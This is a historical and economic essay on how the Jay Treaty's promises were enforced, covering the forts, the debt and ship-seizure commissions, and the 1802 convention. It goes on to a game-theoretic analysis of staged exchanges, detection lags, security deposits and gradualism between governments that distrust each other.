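James Madison, who led the opposition in the House, made his main speech against the treaty on 15 April. The speech, printed as *House Report on the Jay Treaty*, starts from the preamble. If the two governments were not going to ask who was to blame, he expected them to repair their breaches of the 1783 peace with "the most exact and scrupulous reciprocity", and he thought they had not done so at all.

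By Madison's count, Britain had failed to carry out two promises and the United States one. Under the treaty, the United States would keep its promise about the debts in full and pay damages for the delay. Britain would give up the forts but pay nothing for having kept them since the peace, and nothing to the former owners who wanted compensation for the formerly enslaved people who had left with Carleton.

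Supporters of the treaty replied that nobody could put an exact figure on the harm done by holding the forts. Madison answered that commissioners could have tried, since the treaty gave them wide discretion on other subjects, and that even a rough award would have been fairer than none. He seems right about at least part of the loss. At the yearly rate in Hickey, British taxes on the fur trade came to between roughly £500,000 and £650,000 from the peace to the evacuation. A commission could not have awarded the full amount, since it covered the whole trade, but could have used it as a starting point. The cost of the frontier war would have been much harder to assess, because the two countries disagreed about how far Britain had caused the war.

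The treaty's defenders said that the 1783 peace might not have covered the people who had left with Carleton, and that Britain had always denied it did. Madison replied that Britain had accepted the American reading until recently, and had refused to pay only because the Americans were obstructing creditors. He may have been right about what ministers in London said, but Carleton disputed that reading in 1783, so the claim that Britain had "uniformly admitted" it is too strong.

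Another reply to Madison is that Article VII made Britain pay damages for the ships it had seized. Those seizures were a newer grievance, so the payments do not answer his point about the old ones, but they still count in judging the bargain as a whole.

Historians have also disagreed about the terms. Bemis thought an abler negotiator than Jay might have improved them, while in 1993 Stanley Elkins and Eric McKitrick doubted that any other American could have done nearly as well. Hickey argues that historians should judge the treaty by its results, and that by this standard it served the United States far better than its terms suggested. That standard is sensible now, but Madison could not have used it because he had to vote before there were any results.

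Madison's complaint was about what each side owed. The order in which the two sides had to act favored the Americans, who would receive the forts before they paid any creditor. A treaty fairer by Madison's standard might have included damages for the late evacuation but still required the Americans to pay the debts first.

### Would Britain have kept the forts?

Members of Washington's government believed, or at least said, that the handover of the forts depended on the House. On 7 April, James McHenry, the secretary of war, wrote to Robert Oliver, a Baltimore merchant, that the government had "been informed" that Britain would not give up the forts unless the House voted the money (the letter is catalogued as *House of Representatives' battle against the Jay Treaty*). In *John Adams to Abigail Adams, 9 April 1796*, the vice-president named the source as Phineas Bond, the British chargé d'affaires,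 who now "avowed" that the surrender was suspended until the House decided.

These letters are fairly good evidence that Bond said something of the kind. Adams had no need to win over his wife, who already supported the treaty. McHenry's letter was closer to campaigning, since he was writing to a merchant and asked what people in Baltimore thought of the dispute. The two men may also have been repeating the same report, so their letters may not be independent evidence.

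Neither letter shows that London had ordered Bond to wait for the vote. The House received the treaty on 1 March, and Adams wrote less than six weeks later. That was too little time for news of the fight to reach London and for new instructions to come back. Grenville might have foreseen trouble in Congress and told Bond in advance what to do, or Bond might have concluded on his own that he should wait.

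There is better evidence that Grenville set a different condition. In August 1795, a year after Fallen Timbers, the United States had signed the Treaty of Greenville with the Wyandots, Shawnees, Miamis and other Native nations. Article 8 required traders living in their towns or hunting camps to have an American licence. Britain objected that this conflicted with the free trade promised in Article III of the Jay Treaty. According to the editorial notes to the Adams letters, Grenville told Bond about the conflict, and Bond then told the American government that Britain would not evacuate the posts until the two sides agreed that no such treaty could restrict the trade.

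The editors date Grenville's message to 25 March, but that must be roughly when Bond received it, because the *Index to Foreign Relations* lists a letter on the subject from Bond to Timothy Pickering, the secretary of state, dated 26 March. The instructions must have left London weeks earlier, before anyone there could have known what the House would do. The editors attach this account to Adams's remark about Bond and cite no instruction from London about the appropriations. Bond may have made both demands. Alternatively, Federalists, the party that supported the treaty, may have heard a threat about trade and repeated it as a threat about money, although McHenry's wording is specific.

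Article II contained neither condition. Britain could argue that free trade was part of what it had received for leaving, and that it was only asking the Americans to confirm this. It could have made a reasonable case about the money too. If the House had refused the money, it would not have missed a payment, since none was due, but it would have announced in advance that the United States did not intend to perform Article VI. Few governments would give up their collateral right after that. Still, under the treaty as written, Britain had promised to leave by 1 June.

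The Federalists made larger claims in public. On 16 April Zephaniah Swift of Connecticut told the House that rejecting the treaty would cost the country the forts and the compensation for ships, and might lead to war. Fisher Ames of Massachusetts argued much the same on 28 April, according to a note in the Adams letters. Bond's reported statement supports the claim about the forts. The loss of compensation was less certain, and even McHenry called it only a "probability" that Britain would withhold it. The warning of war was a prediction, which Adams shared in private, writing that he found it difficult to see how the country could avoid one. The treaty's opponents denied that rejection would bring war. Britain was still fighting France and had good reason not to start another war, but it could have kept the forts without starting one.

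People outside the government had only rumours to go on. A report from Whitestown, in western New York, described a messenger passing through in April on his way to Niagara. Some people thought he was carrying orders to evacuate, while others connected his errand with the president's refusal to hand over the papers. According to another item in the same newspaper, preserved by Georgia Historic Newspapers, 3,286 people had signed a memorial from New York asking Congress to carry out the treaty. Only three people at a large meeting in Hartford opposed a similar memorial.

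### The vote and the explanatory article

On 29 April the House, sitting as a committee, split 49 to 49 on whether to provide the money, and the chairman broke the tie in favour. The next day opponents tried to add a preamble calling the treaty objectionable, but lost by one vote. The House then resolved by 51 to 48 to carry the treaty into effect, and on 3 May it passed the appropriations bill without a recorded vote.

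The majority had disappeared within a few weeks. On 20 April Adams had noticed that few members had committed themselves on the money, and that some who had supported the call for papers could vote for it without contradicting themselves. He expected public pressure to decide the matter. Fear of losing the forts probably moved some members too, but the petitions, the ship claims and the risk of war also gave them reasons to vote for the money, so it is hard to say how many votes any one of these changed.

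Bond and Pickering signed the *Explanatory Article* on 4 May, the day after the House passed the bill. Under it, no later treaty that Britain or the United States made with another state or a Native nation could reduce the trading rights in Article III. The Senate approved it by 19 to 5 on 9 May, and the United States ratified it and delivered the ratification to Bond the same day. The article confirmed that Native people could also trade freely across the boundary, but the two countries had limited the effect of the Treaty of Greenville without involving the Native nations that had signed it.

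Britain used the forts as security one last time and got what it wanted within six weeks. In the 1780s it had demanded that thirteen legislatures change their laws, and had waited for years. This time Bond asked for a short text that one secretary of state could sign and the Senate could approve in a few days. The demand was also precise enough for both governments to tell when the Americans had met it, unlike Carmarthen's request for "a real Determination".

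### The garrisons leave

McHenry now wrote to Lord Dorchester in Canada. In the letter, catalogued as *Detachments sent to Canada*, he first told Dorchester that the provisions the treaty required of the United States "have been duly made by government", before turning to the American troops who would take over the posts. A Captain Lewis carried the letter to Quebec and was authorized to collect a copy of the evacuation orders.

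The reply, *Notification of Orders Transmitted*, shows that McHenry's dispatch was dated 10 May, the day after the Senate approved the explanatory article. His assurance could therefore have covered the trade question as well as the money. McHenry evidently thought it worth telling Dorchester that the Americans had done their part, although Article II did not require them to prove it.

On 1 June, the treaty deadline, George Beckwith, Dorchester's adjutant general, ordered the commanders to evacuate the north-western posts. Dorchester may have been waiting for McHenry's notice, or he may have timed the orders to the deadline. Beckwith wrote to McHenry on 3 June to acknowledge the dispatch and announce that the orders had gone out, but he did not say that the orders had depended on the dispatch.

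Britain missed the 1 June deadline, partly at the Americans' request. An empty fort would have been open to looting or fire until the new garrison arrived, and Lewis had told the British that Washington would like them to leave guards behind. Beckwith agreed that small guards would protect the posts and buildings until American troops were ready to take over. He saw less need for guards at the small forts on Lake Champlain and at Oswegatchie, which the British would leave within days. An exact handover was unlikely anyway, because the House had argued for most of the spring and the Americans had sent their notice only three weeks before the deadline.

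Lewis returned to Philadelphia on the evening of 27 June with Dorchester's orders for five posts, which the summary of *Evacuation of Posts* lists as Fort Miamis, Detroit, Michilimackinac, Niagara and Oswego. McHenry forwarded the orders for the first three to General Wayne that day. In *Evacuation Orders*, he asked Wayne for a signed statement, in duplicate, of the condition of the works and buildings at each place. The Americans could easily verify this half of the bargain because their own officers would be inside the forts.

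American troops took over Detroit on 11 July. By 11 August, according to the editors of the Adams letters, Britain had handed over all its posts in the Northwest. That was ten weeks after the treaty's deadline and almost thirteen years after the peace. The two governments exchanged ratifications of the explanatory article on 6 October. The earliest date an award to a British creditor could fall due was still three weeks away, and the commission responsible for awards had not yet met.

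## Collecting the debts after the forts were gone, 1797–1805

The debt commission first met in Philadelphia in May 1797, nine months after Britain had handed over the last of its forts in the Northwest. By then Britain could no longer keep Detroit if the Americans refused to pay. The United States eventually paid, but only £600,000, and only after its commissioners had walked out in Philadelphia and Britain had stopped the London commission that was compensating American shipowners.

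### The commission at work

The American commissioners were Thomas Fitzsimons and James Innes, and the British ones were Thomas Macdonald and Henry Pye Rich. They drew lots for the fifth member and got John Guillemard, who was also British, so Britain had a majority on the commission that would decide what the United States owed. Americans had the majority on the London commission, which would decide what Britain owed, because the lot there fell to John Trumbull, an American painter who had been Jay's secretary during the treaty negotiations.

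In Philadelphia, creditors submitted written claims, usually through a general agent, and an agent for the United States answered them. The commissioners used individual claims to settle general questions, and could then apply the answers to the remaining claims. Finding the facts was slow because most debts were more than twenty years old. The American agent complained that he could not investigate debtors without knowing where they lived, and in July 1798 the board ordered claimants to name the state, county and town of each debtor or his heirs.

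### What split the commissioners

The board's members first disagreed about what counted as a legal obstacle to collecting a debt. The board ruled that South Carolina's instalment laws did. It also ruled against Virginia, in a claim by the merchants Cunningham & Co., and noted that on paper Britain had never met the conditions that the state's 1787 repeal set for opening its courts. Britain had now given up the forts, but the Jay Treaty did not require it to pay for the formerly enslaved people who had left with Carleton. Fitzsimons dissented, arguing that British creditors had won many cases in Virginia, that those who lost had never appealed, and that the peace treaty had always overridden state law.

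Wartime paper money caused a worse quarrel. A Maryland law of 1777 had cancelled any debt whose creditor refused to take paper. The executor of an estate left to Daniel Dulany, a British subject, had therefore accepted the paper and given up the bonds. Fitzsimons considered these debts settled. The three British members held that Dulany had lost money because the executor obeyed the law, and that he could claim the difference.

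Another question was whether creditors had to sue before coming to the commission. Article VI covered only losses that the ordinary courts could no longer remedy, so the Americans wanted creditors to try the courts first. In the case of Charles Inglis, a Loyalist clergyman whose property New York had confiscated in 1779, the board asked the American agent why Inglis should bear the cost and delay of a lawsuit that New York's own laws seemed to rule out. Requiring every creditor to sue might have delayed the commission's first award for years, but without any such requirement the United States would have paid debts that solvent planters could have paid themselves.

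The treaty also excluded losses that would have happened anyway, but in the Cunningham case the board put the burden of proving this on the United States. The board would blame the legal obstacles for a debtor's insolvency or for lost evidence unless the Americans could show another cause. Suppose a planter owed £500 in 1775 and died bankrupt in 1790, and his accounts had disappeared. Nobody could prove when he had become insolvent, so the United States would owe the £500. The board did reject debts that creditors had listed as doubtful in 1775, but the Cunningham ruling still probably threatened to add more to the American bill than any other, because so many records had been lost.

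In December 1798 the board took up whether the debts had earned interest during the war. At 5 per cent, eight years of simple interest would add £200 to a debt of £500. The American side argued that creditors had left the country, that Britain had cut off trade, and that courts and juries in seven states generally refused wartime interest. It also relied on Jefferson's argument to Hammond that interest was not part of the debt but damages for late payment. The board called this "an elaborate misapplication of authorities" and pointed out that the same reasoning would abolish interest in peacetime, which the Americans accepted was due. It added that John Adams had suggested in 1786 that Britain give up the wartime interest, which he would have had no reason to do if it were not owed. On this question the board seems to have had the stronger argument, at least on the wording of the peace treaty,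 which had promised creditors "the full value" of their debts.

### The Americans withdraw

A commissioner could block a decision by leaving, because the board needed at least one member from each side. By August 1798 Innes had stopped attending (he died that year), which left Fitzsimons as the only American. Fitzsimons had warned that he would withdraw rather than let the Dulany resolution pass. When the board took it up on 6 August he stayed in his seat, apparently believing that the others would treat him as absent. They voted, and the secretary recorded the resolution as passed. Two days later Fitzsimons read out a protest that it was invalid. Macdonald and Guillemard replied that he had been there throughout and that the board had fixed the date for the vote in advance.

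Samuel Sitgreaves, a lawyer, replaced Innes, but relations did not improve. Timothy Pickering, the secretary of state, thought that Macdonald dominated the other two British members so completely that he had three votes. *Present-Day Relevance of the Jay Treaty Arbitrations* (Schwarzenberger, 1978) also quotes Pickering's complaint that Guillemard deliberated privately with the two British commissioners and arrived at meetings with his mind made up.

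By then the dispute was about who could decide the limits of the commission's powers. The British members wanted to settle this by majority vote. The Americans claimed a right to withdraw from any case they thought was outside the treaty, and in 1799 they withdrew for good. Their fear was reasonable, because a lottery had given the British a majority, and if that majority could define the commission's powers, it was hard to say what would limit the amount the United States owed. But on the commission in London, the two British members denied that the commission could decide its own jurisdiction, while the three Americans insisted that it could. Schwarzenberger concludes that on both commissions the members' legal views followed their countries' interests.

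Lord Grenville, the British foreign secretary, told the British members in London to decide every question "according to the conviction of their consciences". Schwarzenberger remarks that their consciences then "operated wonderfully". Britain thus accepted a ruling that would cost it a lot of money. The American government, by contrast, neither ordered Fitzsimons and Sitgreaves back to work nor replaced them, and Britain regarded this as a breach of the treaty.

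### A second security

Britain answered in 1799 by withdrawing its members from the London commission, which had worked for three years and still had more than four hundred claims to decide. American shipowners seeking compensation now had to wait until the two governments settled the British creditors' claims.

Britain had in effect replaced the forts with a new security, the money it owed to Americans. Unlike the forts, this security put pressure on people who could act on the debts. By 1799 the federal government was liable under Article VI, had income from customs duties, and had to answer to merchants whose claims were stalled in London. Britain could also restore this security quickly by sending two commissioners back to work, whereas it had permanently lost the forts to American troops.

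But the new security did not prevent the breach. The American commissioners withdrew while hundreds of their countrymen's claims were pending, perhaps because they did not expect Britain to retaliate, or because they thought the Philadelphia rulings would cost more than retaliation would. The suspension hurt people who had no part in the dispute over the debts. Britain gained from withholding, as it had with the forts, because it paid no new awards while the suspension lasted.

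Britain's legal position was also open to argument, because Article VII did not make compensation for the ships depend on payment of the debts. Britain could justify the suspension only as a reprisal for an American breach, and it had decided for itself that a breach had occurred. Still, the suspension was more proportionate than the occupation of the forts had been. Jefferson's rule had let an injured government withhold "equivalent articles", and a treaty is unlikely to contain a much closer equivalent to one claims commission than another claims commission.

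### The convention of 1802

The American government first tried to rescue the Philadelphia commission. In *British Debt*, his April 1802 message to Congress, President Jefferson explained that the United States had sought agreed rules on what Article VI meant. When this proved too difficult, his predecessor, John Adams, authorized Rufus King, the American minister in London, to discuss a fixed sum instead. Talks about the amount had begun before Jefferson took office in March 1801. The *Index to Foreign Relations* lists letters from January and February of that year in which John Anstey, whom Britain had appointed to correspond with King about the debts, calculated in detail what Americans owed.

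King and Lord Hawkesbury, Grenville's successor, signed the *Convention Regarding Articles 6 and 7 of the Jay Treaty* on 8 January 1802. Article I cancelled the American liability under Article VI of the Jay Treaty in return for £600,000, which the United States would pay in Washington in three equal annual instalments. It fixed the pound at $4.44 to prevent arguments over the exchange rate. Article II confirmed that creditors could still sue for their debts without legal obstruction. The £600,000 was therefore for debts that creditors could not recover from the debtors themselves, and solvent planters still had to pay what they owed.

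Article III revived the London commission immediately after the signing, without waiting for ratification or for any American money. But it changed when Britain had to pay. The commissioners had previously set the dates for payment of their own awards. Now Britain would pay all of them in three equal annual instalments, due one, two and three years after the exchange of ratifications, exactly when the American instalments were due. The governments exchanged ratifications on 15 July 1802, which gave this timetable:

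| Date | The United States owes | Britain owes |
|---|---|---|
| From 8 January 1802 | Nothing yet | The return of its commissioners to work in London |
| 15 July 1803 | £200,000 | One third of the London awards |
| 15 July 1804 | £200,000 | One third of the London awards |
| 15 July 1805 | £200,000 | One third of the London awards |

Britain again took the first step, but this time it risked very little, since it could have withdrawn its commissioners again before any instalment fell due. After that, the two governments paid their instalments at the same time. If the United States had missed the payment in 1804, Britain would still have held at least a third of what it owed the shipowners. The convention did not allow either government to withhold an instalment because the other had missed one, but both had just seen how Britain would respond. The commission did not finish until 1804, so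 some shipowners must have received their awards too late for the first instalment.

A fixed sum also removed almost everything the Philadelphia commissioners had fought about. Britain only had to confirm that it had received the full amount, and nobody had to establish when a planter became insolvent or whether Maryland's paper money was a legal obstacle.

Congress moved much faster than in 1796. Jefferson sent it the convention on 27 April, and an act providing the whole $2,664,000 became law on 3 May, more than two months before Britain ratified. Jefferson's party had fought the Jay Treaty in the House, and he was careful to acknowledge in his message that Congress was free to decide on the spending. The House also had less to object to, since it knew exactly what it would get and how much it would pay.

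### What the creditors received

In 1791 British merchants had claimed nearly £5 million, and Hickey writes that interest could have added as much as £2 million. The settlement was 12 per cent of the original claims and less than 9 per cent of the total with that interest. The merchants grumbled but had little choice, because their government had accepted the money on their behalf.

That comparison makes the settlement look worse than it was. Officials in both countries agreed that the 1791 figures were inflated, and the British board that later shared out the £600,000 found the same of the claims it received. Its report in The Gazette put those claims at £5,408,766. By then the board had decided claims worth about £1.96 million, accepting £822,133 and rejecting or deducting £1,140,182, or 58 per cent. The board blamed much of the creditors' loss on the war, which had ruined debtors who could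 not have paid even if the courts had stayed open. The Americans had argued nearly the same thing in Philadelphia.

The American members may have had grounds for their panic, even though the British board adopted nearly all of the Philadelphia commission's rulings. Unlike the commission, which was spending American money, the board had good reason to be strict, because it was dividing a fixed sum and each bad claim it accepted left less for the good ones.

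The board had so far paid, or was ready to pay, a fifth of each accepted claim. Even if it had rejected every undecided claim, the £600,000 would have covered only about 73 per cent of those already accepted, before any interest on the fund. Its accounts also show that nearly all of the £600,000 owed by the Americans had reached London. It had put £416,040 into government bills, and the first payments to creditors came to about £164,000, for a total of about £580,000. *Claims*, a later printing of the convention, records that the convention ended "upon fulfillment of its terms".

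### How much Britain paid

Historians give two totals for the London awards to American shipowners. Hickey, relying on Bemis, gives $10,345,000, while Schwarzenberger takes $11,650,000 from John Bassett Moore's history of American arbitrations, published in 1898. The two are almost certainly the same sum in sterling, converted at different rates. £2,330,000 is exactly $11,650,000 at $5 to the pound and $10,345,200 at $4.44. The lower figure is better for comparison with the American payment, because the convention also used $4.44.

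A second problem in working out which country gained overall is that Hickey probably subtracted the debts twice. He puts the United States' net gain from all the payments at $4,874,000, after subtracting both the $2,664,000 paid for the debts and the $2,807,000 he says the country paid to settle British merchants' claims. The larger figure probably already includes the debt settlement, with the remaining $143,000 going to the British shipowners whose claims the London commission also heard.

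| | Hickey's calculation | If the $2,807,000 includes the debts |
|---|---|---|
| Britain paid | $10,345,000 | $10,345,000 |
| The United States paid | $2,807,000 + $2,664,000 | $2,807,000 |
| American net gain | $4,874,000 | $7,538,000 |

The corrected gain is about £1.7 million, nearly three times what the British creditors received. During the suspension, Britain withheld payments that may well have been larger than the £600,000 settlement it was trying to get. Some of the £2,330,000 came from awards before 1799, and nobody could have known the final total in 1802. But Britain might have done better financially by letting both commissions die, so it must have wanted something besides money from the United States.

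### Courts, trade and the fear of war

Trade is the obvious candidate, since the United States was Britain's best customer and Britain had been making commercial concessions to it since the treaty. In 1798, after King complained about a bill on shipping duties, Britain lowered several of them, including the import tax on American cotton. It also let American merchants trade with India more freely than the treaty allowed. Permanently ending compensation to hundreds of American merchants would have fitted badly with this policy.

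Trade also gave the Americans a reason to settle, and the money to do it. According to Hickey, their total foreign trade grew from $68 million in 1794 to $247 million in 1807, and federal income from taxes on it rose from less than $5 million to nearly $16 million, so the government could afford an instalment of $888,000. But trade alone cannot have enforced the promise, because Americans had also bought most of their imports from Britain in the 1780s, and the states had still obstructed the creditors. A Virginia legislator who protected his neighbours from their creditors did not lose access to British goods. By 1802, however, the federal government owed the debt itself, and it also collected the duties and represented the shipowners.

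The federal courts helped some creditors directly. In *Ware v. Hylton*, decided in March 1796, the Supreme Court held that Virginians who had paid their debts to the state treasury still owed their British creditors, because the peace treaty overrode the state law that had allowed those payments. Britain therefore had some evidence, almost three months before it was due to hand over the forts, that American courts would enforce the peace treaty against Americans.

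But a court order was of little use against a debtor who had gone bankrupt, died or moved to Kentucky. Debtors could also win on other grounds. In June 1797 the federal circuit court in Richmond heard a suit, begun in 1793, over a debt due in May 1775. The creditors explained that the war and Virginia's laws had kept them from suing, but the court accepted the defence that they had waited too long. The board that shared out the £600,000 reported that claimants had recovered only comparatively small sums from their debtors during its investigation. The courts could make some solvent debtors pay, but they did nothing to make the United States pay the rest.

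Fear of war probably mattered least. Jay had gone to London in 1794 to avert a war with Britain, but by 1799 the two countries were cooperating, and the United States was fighting an undeclared naval war against France, Britain's enemy. The Americans had reason to stay on good terms with Britain while that fighting lasted, but they made peace with France in September 1800, months before Anstey sent King his calculations and more than a year before they agreed on the £600,000.

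The trading articles of the Jay Treaty expired in 1803, and Jefferson turned down British offers to renew them. The United States still paid the instalments due in 1804 and 1805, and British payments to American shipowners were due on the same days.

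## When splitting an exchange into stages makes promises hold

Governments that do not trust each other can keep to a staged exchange, like the matching instalments of 1802, if each would lose more by cheating than it would save. How much each must stand to lose depends on the size of the steps and how quickly the other side would discover the cheating.

### Ten steps instead of one

Suppose two governments each promise something that the giver values at 10 and the receiver at 16. If both perform, each gains 6. If only one performs, it loses 10 and the other gains 16. Each therefore saves 10 by cheating, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer the exchange to no exchange. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

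With no court to enforce the exchange, only what a government would lose afterwards, such as trade or the chance of later agreements, can deter it from cheating. The value of the *continuing relationship* is what each side would still lose, after the last step, if the other found out that it had cheated. In a single exchange, this value has to be at least 10. If it is, the two governments have a *self-enforcing agreement*, which each keeps without an outside enforcer because it would lose more than it gained by breaking it.

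Now suppose the two governments divide the exchange into ten equal steps, perform their parts of each step at the same time, and stop for good if either cheats. In each step, a government gives up something worth 1 to it and receives something worth 1.6. Cheating at the tenth and last step saves a government 1, so a relationship worth 1 is enough to deter it. Cheating at the ninth would also lose it the net gain of 0.6 from the tenth, so a relationship worth 0.4 is enough. At the eighth, the two remaining steps are worth a net 1.2, more than the 1 saved by cheating, so a government would perform even if it cared nothing for the relationship, as long as it expected the last two steps to go ahead.

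But if neither side cared about the relationship, neither would have reason to expect the other to keep its promises. Both would cheat at the tenth step because nothing follows it. Knowing this, both would cheat at the ninth, and so on back to the first. Economists call this unravelling. Dividing the exchange into ten steps reduces from 10 to 1 what the relationship must be worth for the promises to hold, but cannot reduce it to zero.

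In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Neither wants to pay first. If they divide the money into small contributions, each can keep the other "on short tether to the finish" and never risk more than one contribution. Schelling thought this could work even if the two would never deal with each other again, though strictly speaking it can't, because neither has a selfish reason to make the last contribution.

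Martin and Schlag (2020), in *Split it up to Create Incentives*, prove that such an exchange can still hold if at least one party passes up very small gains from cheating. It might do so because it dislikes breaking a promise, would be embarrassed, or sees a slim chance of doing business again. With enough steps, the gain from cheating on the last one is too small to tempt that party. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, also attaches little importance to unravelling between states, since the argument can fail if the two sides are not sure which step is the last. Few governments can be certain that they will never need each other again, so in practice the size of the last steps is likely to matter more than complete unravelling.

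### When cheating comes to light late

So far we have assumed that each side knows at once whether the other has performed. The *detection lag* is the number of further steps the two sides complete before one notices the other's breach. Suppose the lag is four. A government that stops performing at the sixth step still receives the other's performance at that step and the next four. When the other side finds out, the cheating government has saved 5 and there are no steps left to withhold, so the relationship must be worth at least 5 to deter the breach.

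For an exchange of *n* equal steps with a total cost of *C* to each side and a lag of *L*, the relationship must be worth at least

(*L* + 1) × *C* ÷ *n*

up to a maximum of *C*. The 1 counts the step at which the cheating starts. With ten steps and a lag of nine, a government can cheat from the beginning without the other noticing until the exchange is over. The relationship must again be worth 10, and dividing the exchange has achieved nothing.

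The formula uses the end of the exchange because that is the best time to cheat. A government that starts cheating after the sixth step saves less than 5, and one that starts before it still saves only 5 but loses some of the later steps. But the lag also weakens the early steps. A government that cheats from the first step saves 5 before the other notices, then loses a net gain of 3 from the last five steps, so it will perform only if the relationship is worth at least 2. Without a lag, once the last two steps were secure, the first eight held regardless of what the relationship was worth.

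Making the steps smaller does not cure a delay measured in months. Suppose the exchange lasts ten months and inspectors take four months to discover a breach:

| Number of steps | Cost of each step | Relationship needed if each side notices at once | Relationship needed with a four-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.25 |

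With smaller steps, more of them also pass during the four months. However many steps there are, a cheat can avoid four-tenths of what it promised, so the relationship must always be worth more than 4. Slowing the exchange down works better. If the ten steps took forty months, only one further step would pass before the other side noticed, and a relationship worth 2 would be enough. But a government cannot always slow an exchange down, and a promise not to train a large AI model is of little use if the training can finish before anyone notices.

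The order of the steps can therefore enforce performance even when neither government can check the other before signing. They still have to check each step before they give much more, and how much more they can safely give depends on the value of the relationship.

These results assume that both sides can divide what they owe into equal parts, each worth its share of the whole. They also assume that each side acts as a single decision-maker, that the steps do not change how much it needs the other, and that a gain next year counts as much as a gain today. Finally, they assume that each side eventually notices every breach by the other and never mistakes honest performance for cheating. If a breach at the last of ten steps had only an even chance of being noticed, the relationship would have to be worth 2 instead of 1.

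A delay does less damage when there is no last step, because each player always has something left to withhold, even if they learn late what the other did. In a game that repeats forever, sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation, a result known as the folk theorem. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) extends it to players who see each other's choices after a fixed delay, and Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, extend it to delays of unpredictable length. Players may also be able to make up for poor monitoring with patience, since Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, find that monitoring and patience together limit how strong the incentive to cooperate can be.

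### Hostages and deposits

If the relationship is worth too little to deter cheating, the two sides can add a security. Suppose the relationship is worth 1 to each side and they cannot divide the exchange, so cheating saves 10. If each side hands over something it values at 9 and gets it back only after performing, a cheat would lose both the relationship and the security, worth 10 in total. Rulers once exchanged hostages for this purpose.

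But as with the forts, the holder may prefer to keep the security. If the holder also values it at 9, it gains 9 by keeping it and risks a relationship worth only 1. The security must therefore be worth less to the holder than the relationship is.

Oliver Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, distinguishes commitments, which are reciprocal acts that protect a relationship, from threats, which one side uses to try to gain an advantage over the other. By that test the forts were closer to a threat, because the United States never agreed to pledge them. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will talk. The prisoner could guarantee his silence by confessing to something that would ruin him if it came out, or by doing such a thing in front of the kidnapper. But the kidnapper could also use the secret to blackmail him.

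A third party can hold the security instead, if both sides trust it. In *The security deposit for finitely repeated Prisoner's dilemma*, Deng (2014) has two players leave deposits with a third party, which keeps the deposit of anyone who cheats. If the players can divide their agreement into parts that each leave both of them better off than no cooperation, the deposit has to cover only the most demanding part. In one 29-round example, the players average about 7.4 and 12.4 per round, instead of 6 each without cooperation. They deposit 6 and 20 at the start, but need only 2 and 4 on deposit after the first round, and only 2 each after the thirteenth. Deng acknowledges that even smaller deposits might work.

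In the ten-step exchange, a deposit of 1 from each side, held by a third party, could replace the relationship. With a lag of four, each deposit would have to be 5, and the third party would have to keep it until the results of the last check came in. Governments seldom have a third party they trust this much.

### Whether to start large or small

Equal steps take more rounds than necessary, because only the last few need to be small. Martin and Schlag work through a sale in which the seller's work costs 1 and is worth 2 to the buyer, and both parties ignore gains of 0.01 or less. The exchange takes 50 rounds if the payments are equal, but 18 if the rounds get smaller towards the end.

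The same change greatly strengthens the ten-step exchange. Suppose the last step costs exactly what the relationship is worth. A government that cheats at the ninth step would lose the relationship and the net gain from the last step, which is 0.6 of the last step's cost, so the ninth step can cost 1.6 times as much as the last. Each earlier step can likewise cost 1.6 times as much as the one after it. The first step would then cost about 3.8 and the last about 0.055. A relationship worth 0.055 would be enough to deter cheating at every step, compared with 1 for ten equal steps. Both values assume that each side notices cheating at once.

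Martin and Schlag call this pattern "reverse gradualism". They suggest that someone selling a bicycle by post could send everything except the joint that attaches the handlebars, wait for full payment, and then send the joint. The joint costs little to post, so the seller would gain almost nothing by keeping it, but the buyer needs it to ride the bicycle.

But a large first step is dangerous if the other side may not care about the relationship at all. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, models two partners who are unsure of each other and jointly choose how much to put at stake over time. In the equilibrium he studies, they start small. His later *Starting Small and Commitment* finds that starting small lets trustworthy partners cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first, and that untrustworthy partners reveal themselves quickly. This happens more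 slowly if the partners can renegotiate the plan along the way. A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, gives treaties on arms reductions and troop withdrawals as examples, since countries usually agree to these in phases.

A small first step can let an honest government accept a much higher risk of being cheated. In the example's single exchange, an honest government gains 6 if the other government performs and loses 10 if the other cheats, so it should refuse if it thinks the chance of cheating is above 37.5 per cent. If it could lose only 1 in the first step, and a cheat would reveal itself there, it could accept a chance of up to about 86 per cent.

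But a patient cheat would not reveal itself there. It would gain 7 by performing nine equal steps and cheating at the tenth, but only 1.6 by cheating at the first. In Watson's models waiting is risky, because the partner might also be a cheat and cheat first. A government with an honest partner does not face that risk, so its good conduct at low stakes is weak evidence of what it will do later. Equal steps still protect the honest government, which would finish 4.4 ahead even if it were cheated at the last one.

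Large early steps are best when the two sides know each other well and mainly worry about the end of the exchange. If they doubt each other's intentions, it is best to start small. Governments that have both worries could start small, make the middle steps larger and then shrink them again. Schelling suggests starting with some minor matters "for 'practice'", so that each side can see that the other understands the value of good faith.

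### Steps that nobody can take back

A country that has destroyed its weapons cannot easily rebuild them if the other side cheats. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study an endless exchange in which each player can raise its level of cooperation but never lower it. An injured player can therefore punish the other only by refusing to go further. The players cannot jump straight to full cooperation, because they would then have nothing left to withhold.

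Players who increase their cooperation in stages may never reach full cooperation. In one example, each player's benefit equals the other's level of cooperation, its cost is half the square of its own level, and full cooperation is level 1. If each player values a payoff in the next period at 80 per cent of the same payoff now, the most they can sustain starts at 0.4 and rises towards 0.8. Near full cooperation, a further increase by both players brings almost no net gain, but a player who skips its own increase still saves nearly the full cost of making it. The promise of further increases is then too weak to deter cheating. In disarmament, this would make the last few weapons the hardest to give up.

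The result depends on costs or benefits changing gradually as cooperation grows. If each further step is worth the same up to some limit, as in the ten-step exchange, sufficiently patient players can get as close as they like to full cooperation, but less patient players cannot start cooperating. The shortfall also shrinks as players become more patient, so it gives more reason to expect slow progress than failure.

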